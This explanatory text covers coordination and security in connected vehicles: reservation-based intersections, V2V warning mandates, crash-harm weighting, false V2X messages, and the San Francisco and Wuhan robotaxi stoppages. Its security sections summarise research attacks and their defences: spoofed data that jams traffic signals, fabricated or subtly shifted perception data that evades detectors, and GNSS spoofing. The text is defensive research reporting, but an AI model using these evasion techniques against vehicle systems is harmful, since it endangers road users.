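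The order of the requests breaks the tie between the cars, much as transponder addresses do between aircraft. A car gains nothing by misreporting its arrival time, since it could not use the reservation it got. But it might well send a false request to get priority. Dresner and Stone let ambulances and fire engines mark their requests as urgent, and note that the system would need a secret key or something similar to stop ordinary cars from doing the same.

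A lost message can delay cars but does not cause a collision. A car that receives no confirmation acts as if it has no reservation, while a manager that has sent a confirmation keeps the tiles reserved whether or not the message arrived. Dresner and Stone also gave each intersection its own manager, because a single computer in charge of a whole city would be a very sensitive point of failure.

### How much waiting it saves

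In an early test with one lane in each direction, Dresner and Stone compared reservations with traffic lights on cycles of 10, 30 and 50 seconds. At about one car per second, traffic overwhelmed all the lights, while reservations added less than a tenth of a second to the average journey. With three lanes each way and cars that could turn, the average delay with reservations reached about 0.35 seconds in heavy traffic. A stop sign added about three seconds in light traffic and much more as traffic increased. This was a generous version of a stop sign, since the intersection manager told each stopped car exactly when it could go.

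The first version did not let cars accelerate inside the intersection, so a car that had slowed down to wait for a reservation crossed slowly and held its tiles for longer. That made the next car more likely to have to slow down too. In heavy traffic with a coarse grid, each car crossed more slowly than the last until traffic stopped. This cascade happened even though no car had broken down and every car was obeying the rules. Allowing cars to accelerate as they crossed solved the problem.

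These gains require nearly every car to take part. A human driver cannot book tiles and would wait forever under the pure reservation system. Dresner and Stone therefore designed a hybrid in which people obey ordinary lights and self-driving cars can also cross on red if the manager finds them a free path. When half the drivers were human, the self-driving cars waited less and the humans waited no longer than with ordinary lights. But the average delay fell only modestly until fewer than about one driver in ten was human. At that point the manager could give a green light to one lane at a time and leave most of the intersection free for reservations. The remaining human drivers then waited much longer than everyone else, and in light traffic they waited longer than they would have with ordinary lights.

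Aviral Shrivastava, a computer scientist quoted in Arizona State University's *Smart transportation systems need to reckon with rogues* (2020), expects self-driving cars to share the road with human drivers for a long time.

### When one car crashes

The system saves time by scheduling cars to narrowly miss one another. A car's sensors would register many of these near misses as imminent collisions, so each car ignores the other vehicles it detects in the intersection and relies on its reservation, much as pilots rely on an advisory. If one car departs from the schedule, the others may hit it.

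Dresner and Stone (2008), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Failure at Intersections of Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated crashes at such an intersection. They picked a random point in the intersection, drew two lines through that point and made the first car to cross either line stop instantly. Any car that touched a crashed car also stopped instantly. They then counted crashed cars for another 60 seconds. Traffic was near the system's capacity, at five cars per second with three lanes in each direction and ten per second with six.

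| Response to the crash | Cars crashed, 3 lanes | Cars crashed, 6 lanes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 90.9 |
| Manager refuses all new requests | 2.63 | 3.23 |
| Manager also broadcasts a warning, and 60% of cars receive it | 1.89 | 2.69 |
| Manager also broadcasts a warning, and all cars receive it | 1.36 | 1.77 |

These averages include the first car. With no response, cars kept driving into the wreckage until it filled the intersection and extended into the approaching lanes.

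With six lanes, refusing new requests achieved more than 98% of the possible improvement without any warning messages. This worked because cars stay out of the intersection unless they have permission to enter. The warning mainly helped cars that already had reservations, which kept arriving for about three seconds. Dresner and Stone first considered telling every car to brake at once, but this turned out to be less safe because a car that would have cleared the intersection would instead stop in it and become another obstacle.

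The table assumes that the manager learns of the crash immediately. In further simulations, Dresner and Stone found that each second of delay did about as much harm as having a fifth of the cars miss the warning. After five seconds, the warning was essentially useless.

### Would larger but rarer crashes be safer?

Dresner and Stone argue that the system could make roads safer even if each crash involved more cars. They take their worst result with the manager responding, 3.23 cars per crash, and assume that a crash today involves only one. Fewer cars would then crash overall if the system prevented more than about 70% of crashes. They cite a US government report that attributed over 95% of accidents to driver error. If self-driving cars eliminated all of those, the remaining 5% would involve 0.05 × 3.23 = 0.16 times as many cars as today, a reduction of 84%.

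The arithmetic is right, and counting only one car in today's crashes favours human drivers. The same arithmetic also shows how much depends on the manager's response:

| Cars per crash | Share of crashes the system must prevent to break even | Cars crashed, relative to today, if it prevents 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.77 | 44% | 0.09 |
| 3.23 | 69% | 0.16 |
| 27.9 | 96.4% | 1.4 |
| 90.9 | 98.9% | 4.5 |

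If the manager did not respond, the system would wreck more cars than human drivers do, even with driver error completely gone.

The argument is based on the number of cars that crash, but the number of people hurt is what matters. With 3.23 cars per crash and 95% fewer crashes, each crashed car could injure up to six times as many people as one does today without raising total injuries. That margin is comfortable, but the simulations cannot show whether it is enough, because they left out the physics of impact and the collision speeds they recorded were not compared with those of ordinary crashes.

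The assumption that removing human error adds no other kind of error is weaker, because software also misjudges things. New kinds of failure could cause crashes at up to about 26% of today's total rate, on top of the 5% that remain, before the system reached the break-even point. A mature system might stay well below this limit, but a figure for human error can't establish that it would.

The simulations also start with a single failed car at a single intersection. If every intersection ran the same software, a bad update could cause crashes at hundreds of them on one day. As with the 1,000 machines that shared a service, the average number of failures need not change, but ambulance crews and hospitals would find it much harder to handle them all at once.

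Correlation raises the average number of cars wrecked per crash when the fault that causes a crash also disables the response to it. If the manager fails to respond to one crash in 1,000, the average with six lanes rises only from 3.23 cars to 3.32. If it fails to respond to half of them, the average is 47, and the system wrecks more than twice as many cars as human drivers do, even with 95% fewer crashes. A manager with a faulty record of which tiles are free could plausibly grant conflicting reservations and then fail to detect the resulting collision. Ice can have the same effect by making one car slide and preventing the cars behind it from stopping when they receive the warning.

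So the argument holds if crashes have separate causes and the manager responds to them reliably. Detecting crashes independently, such as with roadside cameras that do not rely on the manager's software, would make a reliable response more likely. Even with a perfect response, cars that stop safely can block the road, as stalled robotaxis have done.

### Warnings between ordinary cars

A more modest scheme leaves the driver in charge and uses radio only for warnings. In January 2017, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, proposed requiring a radio in every new car and light truck. The radio would broadcast the vehicle's speed, heading and braking over a range of at least 300 metres, including to vehicles around a corner or hidden behind a truck. NHTSA expected manufacturers to develop warnings once the radios were common, and did not propose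 requiring any particular ones.

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; V2V Communications* (2017) estimated the effect of two vehicle-to-vehicle warnings, one about crossing traffic at an intersection and one about oncoming traffic during a left turn. It estimated that by 2051, with nearly all vehicles equipped, the warnings would prevent 425,000 to 595,000 crashes and save 955 to 1,321 lives a year. In the early 2010s, police recorded about 5.5 million crashes a year, and about 33,000 people died, so this would be roughly 8–11% of crashes and 3–4% of deaths. NHTSA's *v2v communications factsheet* gives a lower estimate of 780 to 1,080 lives saved a year and adds that the warnings would prevent 190,000 to 270,000 injuries.

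The benefits would come slowly because a warning needs a radio in both cars. If a tenth of cars have one and cars meet at random, one meeting in a hundred is between two equipped cars, rising to one in four when half of cars have one. NHTSA expected the total benefits to overtake the total costs only between 2029 and 2032, even if the requirement took effect from 2021.

This is also why the agency wanted a mandate. The equipment would add between $135 and $301 to the cost of a vehicle, and the first buyers would get almost nothing for it. Buyers have good reason to want a radio only if they expect other cars to have one, so the market could settle with radios in every car or in none. That makes this closer to a coordination problem than to a social dilemma. A reservation system has an advantage here because even the first self-driving car to use an equipped intersection could cross on red.

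NHTSA withdrew the proposal in November 2023 and gave two reasons (Federal Register, 2023). The proposal had relied on a short-range radio technology called DSRC, but cellular V2X, a newer alternative based on mobile-phone standards, had since won industry support. In 2020 the Federal Communications Commission had also given 45 of the 75 megahertz set aside for vehicles to unlicensed uses such as Wi-Fi, and had decided that vehicle communication in the rest would move to cellular V2X. Most organisations that commented on the proposal had supported a mandate. NHTSA said that V2X still held "tremendous promise" but that it would need to do significant further analysis before deciding whether to set a standard.

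The United States, Europe and China have taken different approaches. The US Department of Transportation's 2024 plan relies on grants and targets, including V2X on a fifth of the National Highway System by 2028, and does not require carmakers to install it. In Europe, Volkswagen has fitted a radio system closely related to DSRC to the Golf since 2019, also without a mandate. China chose cellular V2X, and in 2024 its government selected 20 pilot areas to equip roads and vehicles together by 2026. Cars stay on the road for many years, so none of the three is likely to be near the almost universal coverage that NHTSA assumed in its estimate. The two kinds of radio also cannot communicate directly with each other, so a region that uses both gets less protection than it would if all its equipped cars used the same kind.

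### Agreeing on how to crash

Reservations and warnings are meant to prevent collisions, while "Ethical V2X", the proposal behind the earlier example of three braking cars, also deals with unavoidable ones. In Halmstad University's *Solving traffic challenges with communicating cars* (2024), Galina Sidorenko describes it as a way to decide "how the crash should occur". In Sidorenko's example, three cars carrying different numbers of passengers cooperate to save as many people as possible.

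To compare possible crashes, Sidorenko and colleagues need a measure of harm. For car 1 in a collision with car 2, they use

harm to car 1 = m₂/(m₁ + m₂) × Δv

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and Δv is the difference in speed just before impact. If a vehicle hits one a third of its mass at a relative speed of 10 m/s, the lighter one suffers a harm of 7.5 and the heavier one 2.5. The two figures always add up to Δv. Each car's harm is then multiplied by a weight for its "importance", and the middle car chooses the braking force that makes the weighted total as small as possible.

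The weights can determine who gets hurt. Suppose three cars of equal mass are in a line. The middle car can either brake gently and hit the car in front at 6 m/s, or brake hard and be hit from behind at 8 m/s. The front car has four people in it, and the other two have one each.

| Middle car's choice | Harm to front car | Harm to middle car | Harm to rear car | Total, equal weights | Total, weighted by occupants |
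|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake gently | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 15 |
| Brake hard | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |

With equal weights, the middle car brakes gently and the rear car escapes. If the weights are instead based on the number of occupants, and the messages, brakes and road stay the same, the middle car brakes hard and the person in the rear car is hurt to protect the four in front.

Sidorenko and colleagues leave the choice of weights to others. Someone would have to choose them long before any emergency, because cars would routinely broadcast their weights along with their masses and braking power. A human driver who swerves or brakes in a panic isn't following a policy, but when cars use a formula, regulators and manufacturers have to state openly whether anyone's safety counts for more, even if they choose equal weights.

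Coordination also takes time. The cars behind wait until an agreed moment to brake, so that both are likely to have received the warning. For a 1% chance that the plan fails, Sidorenko and colleagues calculate that the middle car waits about 140 milliseconds and the rear car about 160. At 20 m/s, they travel 2.8 and 3.2 metres while waiting. If the rear car misses the warning, the middle car may brake gently under a plan that the rear car is not following.

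Sidorenko and colleagues require that a coordinated plan's expected total harm be no higher than if each car braked as hard as it could once warned. In their hardest example, hard braking gave a 1.8% chance of avoiding all collisions and the coordinated plan gave none. But the plan had an 88.7% chance of keeping total harm to 2 or less, compared with 1.8% for hard braking. The plan is clearly better in this case, but the requirement applies only to total harm, so a plan can meet it and still leave the people in one car worse off than if nobody had coordinated.

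A car that reported more passengers than it carried would get more protection at its neighbours' expense, which gives people a reason to cheat. If every car exaggerated by the same factor, the system would make the same choices as if every report were accurate, but any car that reported accurately while the others exaggerated would lose protection. This is a social dilemma inside a system designed to handle forced harm. Secure radios alone cannot solve it, because a digital signature can prove which car sent a message but not how many people are inside.

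## False messages in vehicle networks

A car could misreport its position or speed as easily as its passenger count, and the signature would still be valid. Most research on V2X security therefore concerns senders that have genuine credentials but transmit false data, either because someone has tampered with the car or because its equipment has given wrong readings. The false aircraft alerts at Washington exploited a simpler weakness, since collision avoidance signals carry no signature.

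### What a signature proves

In the American system, a car broadcasts a basic safety message up to ten times a second. The message includes the time and the car's position, speed and recent path. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes how carmakers and the US Department of Transportation planned to protect these messages.

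Each car holds a secret key and a certificate from an authority that vouches for the matching public key. The car uses the secret key to compute a signature from the contents of each message. A receiver checks the signature against the car's public key and the certificate against the authority's public key. If both checks succeed, the message came from a device with a valid certificate and nobody altered it on the way. Receivers can therefore reject messages from anyone who has a radio but no certificate. But the checks would also succeed if the car's speed sensor were broken, or if its owner had modified the radio unit to broadcast a position 50 metres from its true one.

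A car that always used the same certificate would be easy to track, because anyone with receivers in two places could match its messages. Each car would therefore get many pseudonymous certificates, which do not identify the car or its owner, and would switch between them about every five minutes. For 300 million vehicles, the system would issue about 300 billion certificates a year, or 1,000 per vehicle. The largest existing system Brecht and colleagues knew of, for payment cards, issued fewer than ten billion. Separate organisations would run different parts of the system, so at least two would have to collude to track a car.

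### Expelling a car that sends false data

Pseudonyms make it harder to expel a car, because a conventional revocation list would need an entry for each of its certificates and would soon grow too long to distribute. Brecht and colleagues solve this by putting a number called a linkage value in each certificate. One car's linkage values look unrelated to outsiders, but when the authority revokes the car, it publishes a single entry that lets receivers recognise all the car's remaining certificates. Receivers with little memory may keep only the most serious entries, but they must have room for at least 10,000, which is enough for one car in 30,000 in a fleet of 300 million.

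The list protects only cars that have received it. Getting it to them in time is still difficult where many vehicles share the airwaves, according to *Towards a Zero Trust Decentralized Identity Management System for Secure Autonomous Vehicles* (2025).

Engineers call the task of spotting false messages misbehaviour detection, a term that covers faulty equipment as well as malice. Each car looks for anomalies in the messages it receives and reports them to a central misbehaviour authority, which decides which devices to revoke. Brecht and colleagues left the detection methods to later work.

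Some false messages are much easier to detect than others. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) uses a standard set of simulated examples: a position that never changes, a position shifted by a constant amount, random positions, random speeds, and correct data sent late. A car travelling at 20 m/s moves 20 metres in a second, so a message reporting that speed is inconsistent with a position that stays the same for a whole second. Random positions imply impossible jumps. But a constant shift moves the entire path, so position, speed and heading still agree. A receiver needs outside evidence to detect it, such as a camera image or a map on which the reported path runs through a building.

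Detectors also have to avoid flagging genuine messages. A car with 100 neighbours that each broadcast ten times a second receives 1,000 messages a second. If a detector wrongly flagged only 0.1% of them, it would reject one genuine message every second. The authority therefore has good reason to wait for many reports before it revokes a car, but a car that is sending false data can continue in the meantime.

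The risk assessment behind the American design assumed that messages would only trigger warnings to drivers. The main danger was then that drivers would switch the system off after too many false warnings, and even someone who broke into the certificate system could not make collisions more likely than they would be without V2X. This reasoning fails if cars brake automatically. In *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles*, Medam (2026) points out that a car then has about 100 milliseconds, the interval between messages, to decide whether an emergency alert is real, and that discarding a genuine alert may be as dangerous as obeying a false one. Medam proposes that software in the car decide within 10 milliseconds and pass doubtful cases to a roadside computer, which would have another 50. A car moving at 20 m/s travels only 1.2 metres in those 60 milliseconds. The design is untested,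 and it helps only if the roadside computer has evidence that the car lacks.

### One car against a traffic signal

The best-known demonstration of what false data can do is *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2018). It examined the Intelligent Traffic Signal System (I-SIG), which uses cars' messages to decide how long each traffic light stays green. The US Department of Transportation had sponsored I-SIG, and developers had tested it at real intersections in Arizona and California. It had reduced total delay by 26.6%. Chen and colleagues ran the same software in a traffic simulator and added one car with valid credentials that sent false data about its own movements.

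They took 873 snapshots of traffic at moments when the software had to plan the lights, and tried every false report the car could make. With the standard settings, the most harmful report increased total delay by an average of 68.1%. If total delay without I-SIG is 100, then

delay under attack = 100 × (1 − 0.266) × (1 + 0.681) ≈ 123.4

which gives the paper's figure of 23.4% more delay than with no system at all. The arithmetic is correct, but it combines the saving reported from earlier tests with an increase simulated at a generic intersection. The 23.4% is therefore less certain than the finding that one car could do serious harm.

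I-SIG typically plans for more than 100 cars at once, but a single report of a late car could delay all the others, even if that car did not exist. Suppose 40 cars are waiting on a side road, and one car on the main road will arrive 20 seconds after the rest. Keeping the main road's light green for it would delay the waiting cars by a combined 40 × 20 = 800 seconds, while making it wait for the next green might delay it by 50. Software that minimised total delay would make the late car wait. But I-SIG planned only two stages ahead, so each direction got just one green in the plan. It also ranked plans first by how few cars they left unserved, and only then by total delay, so it could keep the light green for the late car.

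The developers took this shortcut because the roadside computer had to finish each plan within about five to seven seconds. Planning three stages took more than three seconds, which they considered too risky. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, two-stage planning caused only 6.5% more delay than five-stage planning when cars sent accurate data. The difference was much larger when some of the data was false. Five-stage planning then limited the increase in delay to 11.5% when every car had a radio. Ordinary performance tests would not have revealed this advantage, because the cars in them send accurate data.

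Better planning was not enough when only some cars had radios. When fewer than 95% of cars have them, I-SIG estimates the positions of the other cars from the cars that do, and a single false report could make it infer a queue that did not exist. Chen and colleagues also simulated a real intersection, using traffic they had counted from an hour of video, and kept the false car active throughout.

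| Share of cars with radios | Increase in total delay, two-stage planning | Increase in total delay, five-stage planning |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.7% | 4.8% |
| 75% | 61.7% | 181.6% |
| 50% | 64.2% | 193.3% |
| 25% | 46.2% | 133.2% |

Five-stage planning did worse in mixed traffic because it could postpone the same real cars repeatedly. Queues overflowed the left-turn lanes and blocked the lanes beside them. During the jam in one run, about 22% of cars took more than seven minutes to make a trip that normally took half a minute. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take 25 to 30 years for 95% of cars to have radios, so mixed traffic would be normal for decades.

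In *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*, Shen, Wan and colleagues later tested a defence that uses roadside cameras or laser scanners to check what cars report. These sensors typically cover about 100 metres, whereas the radios reach 300 or more. Beyond the sensors' range, the defence estimates where each car should be using a standard model of how drivers follow the car ahead. It then recalculates the signal plan without the most suspicious cars to measure how much they affect it. In simulation, it detected at least 95% of attacks, with a false alarm rate of 7% or less.

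Those rates are good enough for some responses but not for others. If one case in 1,000 involved false data, a detector that caught 95% of attacks and wrongly flagged 7% of honest cases would raise about 74 false alarms for each attack it caught. This would be tolerable if the signal only ignored one car for a few seconds, but not if every alarm led to a revoked certificate. At traffic signals, there is time to check an alarm before acting on it. Shen and colleagues note that the congestion takes about 18 minutes to build up, while waiting six seconds for more sensor data is enough to locate most of the cars without radios.

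### Seeing round corners with other cars' sensors

Cars can share what their sensors detect as well as their own positions. In shared perception, they pool this data so that each car can detect things its own sensors miss, such as a pedestrian behind a truck. Most systems use LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. The cars can exchange raw measurements, data partly processed by a neural network, or a finished list of objects.

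*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) tested whether one car sending false data could make another car detect a nonexistent car or miss a real one. The study used 300 simulated scenarios for each goal, with three to five connected cars per scenario.

| What the cars share | Attempts that added a false car | Attempts that hid a real car |
|---|---|---|
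| Raw measurements | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Partly processed data | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| List of objects | 98.7% | 0.3% |

If cars share lists, a dishonest car can easily add an entry but cannot remove one that an honest car has contributed. The other two methods merge data from all the cars before looking for objects, so false data can overwhelm true data. Designers prefer these methods because they detect objects more accurately when every car is honest.

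The same researchers recorded sensor data from three real cars on the roads at Mcity, a University of Michigan test site, and used it to emulate attacks on Baidu's Apollo driving software. In one scenario, Apollo stopped during a right turn to give way to a car that was not there. In another, false data hid a car from Apollo, which pulled out in front of it and caused a simulated collision.

As a defence, Zhang and colleagues had the cars exchange simple maps that mark each area as free, occupied or unknown. The system raises an alarm if it detects an object where an honest car's map shows free space, or if a map shows something on the road where the system detects nothing. This caught 91.5% of attacks, with a false alarm rate of about 3%. In the Mcity scenarios, the alarm came at least 1.5 seconds before a collision or hard braking, and 2.1 seconds before in the hidden car scenario.

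An automated car travelling at 20 m/s may just be able to stop for a stationary obstacle 1.5 seconds ahead. The obstacle is 30 metres away, and braking at 8 m/s² takes 25 metres, which leaves a quarter of a second to react. A human driver would probably react too late to stop in time, though braking would still reduce the impact.

The check works only if at least one honest car can see the place. The receiving car can check places in its own view, but shared perception is most useful for places it cannot see, where it depends on its neighbours. Suppose five other cars can see a spot hidden from the receiving car. If one car in ten takes part in the system, the chance that at least one of the five can check the spot is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If half of all cars take part, it is 97%. The defence is therefore weakest in the early years of deployment. When two maps disagree about a hidden place, the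 check also does not show which is wrong, and voting helps only if most of the cars voting are honest.

### Errors too small to notice

Two of the same researchers later helped develop an attack that usually evades this defence. The attack, described in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026), uses false data to shift a real car's apparent position by at most half a metre at a time, without adding or hiding a car. The true and false outlines overlap so much that the difference falls below the alarm threshold, which has to allow for ordinary measurement errors. But software that tracks the car over several frames may register the shifts as sideways movement and predict that the car is about to change lanes.

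The map-based check caught only 5–13% of these attacks in driving scenarios. With simulated sensor data, the attack brought another car's predicted path within three metres of the receiving car in 19–50% of cases, depending on the perception model and how much the attacker knew. With data recorded from real vehicles, the figure was 7–11%, so the simulated results may overstate the danger on real roads.

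The researchers then ran the attack in a driving simulator where the receiving car could respond. The car braked on a clear road in 9 of 12 trials. In 4 of 10 trials with a stopped vehicle partly blocking the lane, false data made the vehicle appear out of the way, and the car braked dangerously late. The samples are small, but they show that errors of half a metre can change what a car does.

Zhang, Zhang and Mao also propose a defence called PoseGuard. It picks out the objects that could affect the car's next move. If the pooled data and the car's own sensors disagree about where one of these objects is, PoseGuard compares what each car sent about the small area around that object. Earlier methods that compare whole scenes miss the attack because it changes less than 0.3% of the data. PoseGuard takes under five milliseconds. It caught 58–84% of attacks in simulated scenarios and about half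 of those that used recorded real data, with a 5% false alarm rate in both cases.

PoseGuard succeeds largely because the attacker has to send unusually strong signals to outweigh the honest cars. In separate tests on single frames, it caught only 9–15% of attacks that used signals of normal strength. Such attacks still moved the target to roughly the intended place in 42–68% of cases, compared with 75–94% for the full attack. An attacker who wants to avoid PoseGuard therefore has to accept a lower success rate. Zhang, Zhang and Mao themselves say that it is "not an assured cure".

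### Honest cars that send false messages

A car can also send false data when nobody has tampered with it. V2X units get their position from navigation satellites, whose signals are so weak at ground level that a nearby transmitter can imitate them. In *GNSS Spoofing Threat for V2X communications*, Jiménez, Arquero-Gallego and colleagues (2026) used a low-cost radio to test this on commercial equipment from Commsignia. The false satellite signals made an unmodified vehicle unit report that it was driving through Madrid at up to 200 km/h, and a roadside unit accepted the reports.

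Some reports of the false journeys implied an implausible acceleration of nearly 20 m/s², about twice that of a falling object, yet nothing in the system flagged them. A simple limit on acceleration would have caught these reports, but not a slower, more careful deception. The experiment used one manufacturer's units on a test bench, so it does not show that every V2X product has the same weakness. Receivers can now authenticate signals from Europe's Galileo satellites, but according to Jiménez and colleagues, the use of this authentication in V2X is at a very early stage.

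One transmitter sending false satellite signals could also mislead many cars at once. Jiménez and colleagues calculated that their transmitter would have a range of between 91 and 547 metres, which could include dozens of cars on a busy road. Defences that depend on honest neighbours might then fail, because the false signals could mislead those neighbours too. The map-based check needs accurate positions to line up the maps, and its designers tested it with errors of no more than 0.2 metres. However, receivers that pick up the same false signal tend to calculate the same position, so several cars reporting the same position would be a strong clue that the signal is false.

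The effects of a false message can also spread through accurate messages. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, published by Gaber, Wahid and colleagues in November 2026, simulates cars that respond to false messages and then broadcast their new movements. In one sequence, a stationary attacker reported that it was accelerating. Car A started to move in response and accurately reported its movement. Less than a second after the first false report, car B received A's message and began to accelerate as well. Checking A's message would not have stopped this small cascade, because the message was accurate.

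Gaber and colleagues simulated 1,870 vehicles, a fifth of them attackers, and tested 76 types of attack in nine groups. There were 66 collisions without any attack, 105 when attackers sent false speeds, and between 60 and 76 in each of the other eight groups. Combining all nine groups again produced 66. Since they used one traffic scenario with fixed random seeds, differences of ten or so collisions may be due to chance. The increase to 105 is much larger, but only 17 of those collisions involved a car that was acting on false data at the time.

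The simulation also made the cars unusually easy to deceive. The researchers turned off message security, and the 150 cars that responded to messages did so without the simulator's usual check for a safe following distance. One of them drove into a stationary car that had reported a speed of 46 m/s. A real car with working radar would probably have braked, so the collision counts are not forecasts, but they do show how much safety a car loses if messages override its own sensors.

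### When should a car believe a message?

None of these studies documents a malicious attack on a V2X system in everyday use. Chen, Shen, Gaber and their colleagues used simulations, the two studies of shared perception added recordings from real vehicles, and Jiménez and colleagues attacked real units on a test bench. Medam calls attacks with multiple false identities a demonstrated threat in deployed systems, but cites experimental evidence. The lack of known attacks is only weakly reassuring. Real-world deployment remains limited, according to *Performance Evaluation of V2X Communication Using Large-Scale Traffic Data* (2026), so attackers have had few targets. A false message with a valid signature may also leave no obvious trace.

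A car's own sensors are the most dependable defence against false messages, since they work even if other cars are dishonest or have no radios. But they cannot confirm warnings about things out of sight, and such warnings are the main reason for having V2X. One possible fallback is to let unconfirmed messages make a car more cautious but never less. The car would not treat shared data as proof that a space is empty, so false data could not make it ignore an obstacle that its own sensors had detected. If it received an unconfirmed warning, it would slow gently while it looked for confirmation. A car travelling at 20 m/s that brakes at 2 m/s² for one second slows to 18 m/s, which shortens a later emergency stop from 25 metres to about 20. If the warning is false, the car loses a little time and the car behind has to slow slightly.

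Under this rule, an attacker could still cause delays, and cars would sometimes brake too little in response to a genuine warning. The rule also would not work at reservation-based intersections, where cars have to trust the schedule over their own sensors. False data there could cause a crash that a more cautious car would have avoided.

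## Robotaxi fleets that stopped together

Robotaxis already stop and ask a person for help when they are unsure what to do. This fallback works well for one car at a time, but in San Francisco in December 2025 and apparently in Wuhan in March 2026, many cars in a fleet used it during the same evening and blocked the roads. The cars did not coordinate their stops, but they shared software, a network and a pool of human assistants, any of which could act as a common cause.

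### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across nearly a third of the city. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis there, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car first requests confirmation from a remote assistant that it can go, and waits for the answer. The assistant sends advice but does not drive the car.

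Waymo's first account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but that a spike in requests for confirmation created a backlog. Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Signals began to fail at around noon, and the cars coped for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level, and some cars stayed at dark intersections waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

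Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some stops had causes other than the blackout, such as ordinary congestion, and one car could account for several. In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases, according to the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Waymo had at first declined to give the commission the number, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

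City records in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) list 42 incidents involving self-driving cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a crew on its way to a fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent most of two hours and 36 minutes on hold. The hotline was supposed to be a backup when remote assistants could not move a car, but the blackout overloaded both the hotline and the assistants.

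The agency concedes that it is hard to separate the harm the cars caused from the harm the blackout caused. It also thinks its count is too low, because staff had more urgent work than writing reports. Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. Suspending the service could not clear the streets at once, because cars with passengers finished their trips and empty cars had to reach a depot or a place to park.

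### How the backlog grows

The Voice of San Francisco reported after a city hearing in March 2026 that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. At the hearing, the company would not say how many cars there were per assistant. It has not published how many requests the assistants receive either, so the numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose 100 assistants take 30 seconds over each request and together clear 200 a minute. On an ordinary evening 150 requests arrive each minute, and few cars wait long. A blackout then doubles this to 300 a minute for 20 minutes. The backlog grows by 100 a minute and reaches 2,000, so the last request made during the surge waits 2,000/200 = 10 minutes. Of the 6,000 requests in those 20 minutes, 4,800 wait more than two minutes. When requests fall back to 150 a minute, the assistants reduce the backlog by only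 50 a minute, so they need another 40 minutes to clear it.

This example assumes that waiting cars cause no further requests, but a stopped car can block the cars behind it, which then need help too. Suppose every 100 waiting cars generate another 10 requests a minute. If B is the backlog t minutes after the blackout begins, then

dB/dt = 300 + 0.1B − 200, so B = 1,000(e^(0.1t) − 1)

After 20 minutes the backlog is about 6,400 instead of 2,000, and it is much harder to clear. At the ordinary rate of requests, the assistants can handle 50 more a minute than they receive, but a backlog of 500 generates enough extra requests to take up that spare capacity. The backlog passes 500 after about four minutes. From then on it would keep growing even if every traffic light came back on, until the fleet had no more moving cars to block or somebody intervened.

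Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have trouble. He called the episode an "operational management failure" and did not think the cars' software had failed. The example supports the advice to act early, because by the time an operator has proof of a serious problem, the backlog may already be sustaining itself.

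Before Waymo had explained the stoppages, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a poor system for ranking and assigning requests could cause longer delays than a shortage of assistants alone. Smith had also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. To clear such a jam, an operator may have to free particular cars first, which Smith thought would be difficult under an approach that "treats each AV as independent rather than as part of a broader system". If five cars are waiting in one lane, an answer to the third is useless until the first two have moved, and by then it may be out of date. Answering requests strictly in order of arrival would therefore waste some of the assistants' time when they were busiest.

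### The Wuhan outage

At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan began receiving reports that driverless taxis were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The taxis belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reported that a traffic officer put the number of affected taxis at 100 or more and that police blamed a "system failure".

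Police said nobody was hurt, although videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped cars. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, interviewed a passenger, Lu Guanggu, whose car stopped on an elevated section of a ring road. The trip should have taken about 20 minutes but took nearly two hours. Lu could have opened the door but stayed inside because of the heavy traffic.

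"System failure" could describe almost any cause. Lu heard an automated message that mentioned a "network issue". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a communication breakdown between the cars and Baidu's central system was more likely than a fault in the driving software. A hundred days after the outage, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) also gave a lost connection to Baidu's cloud platform as the cause, but named no source. A lost connection is the best explanation so far, but no official finding has confirmed it. According to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), a Wuhan transport official promised on 2 April that the authorities would publish their findings. In September, Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed.

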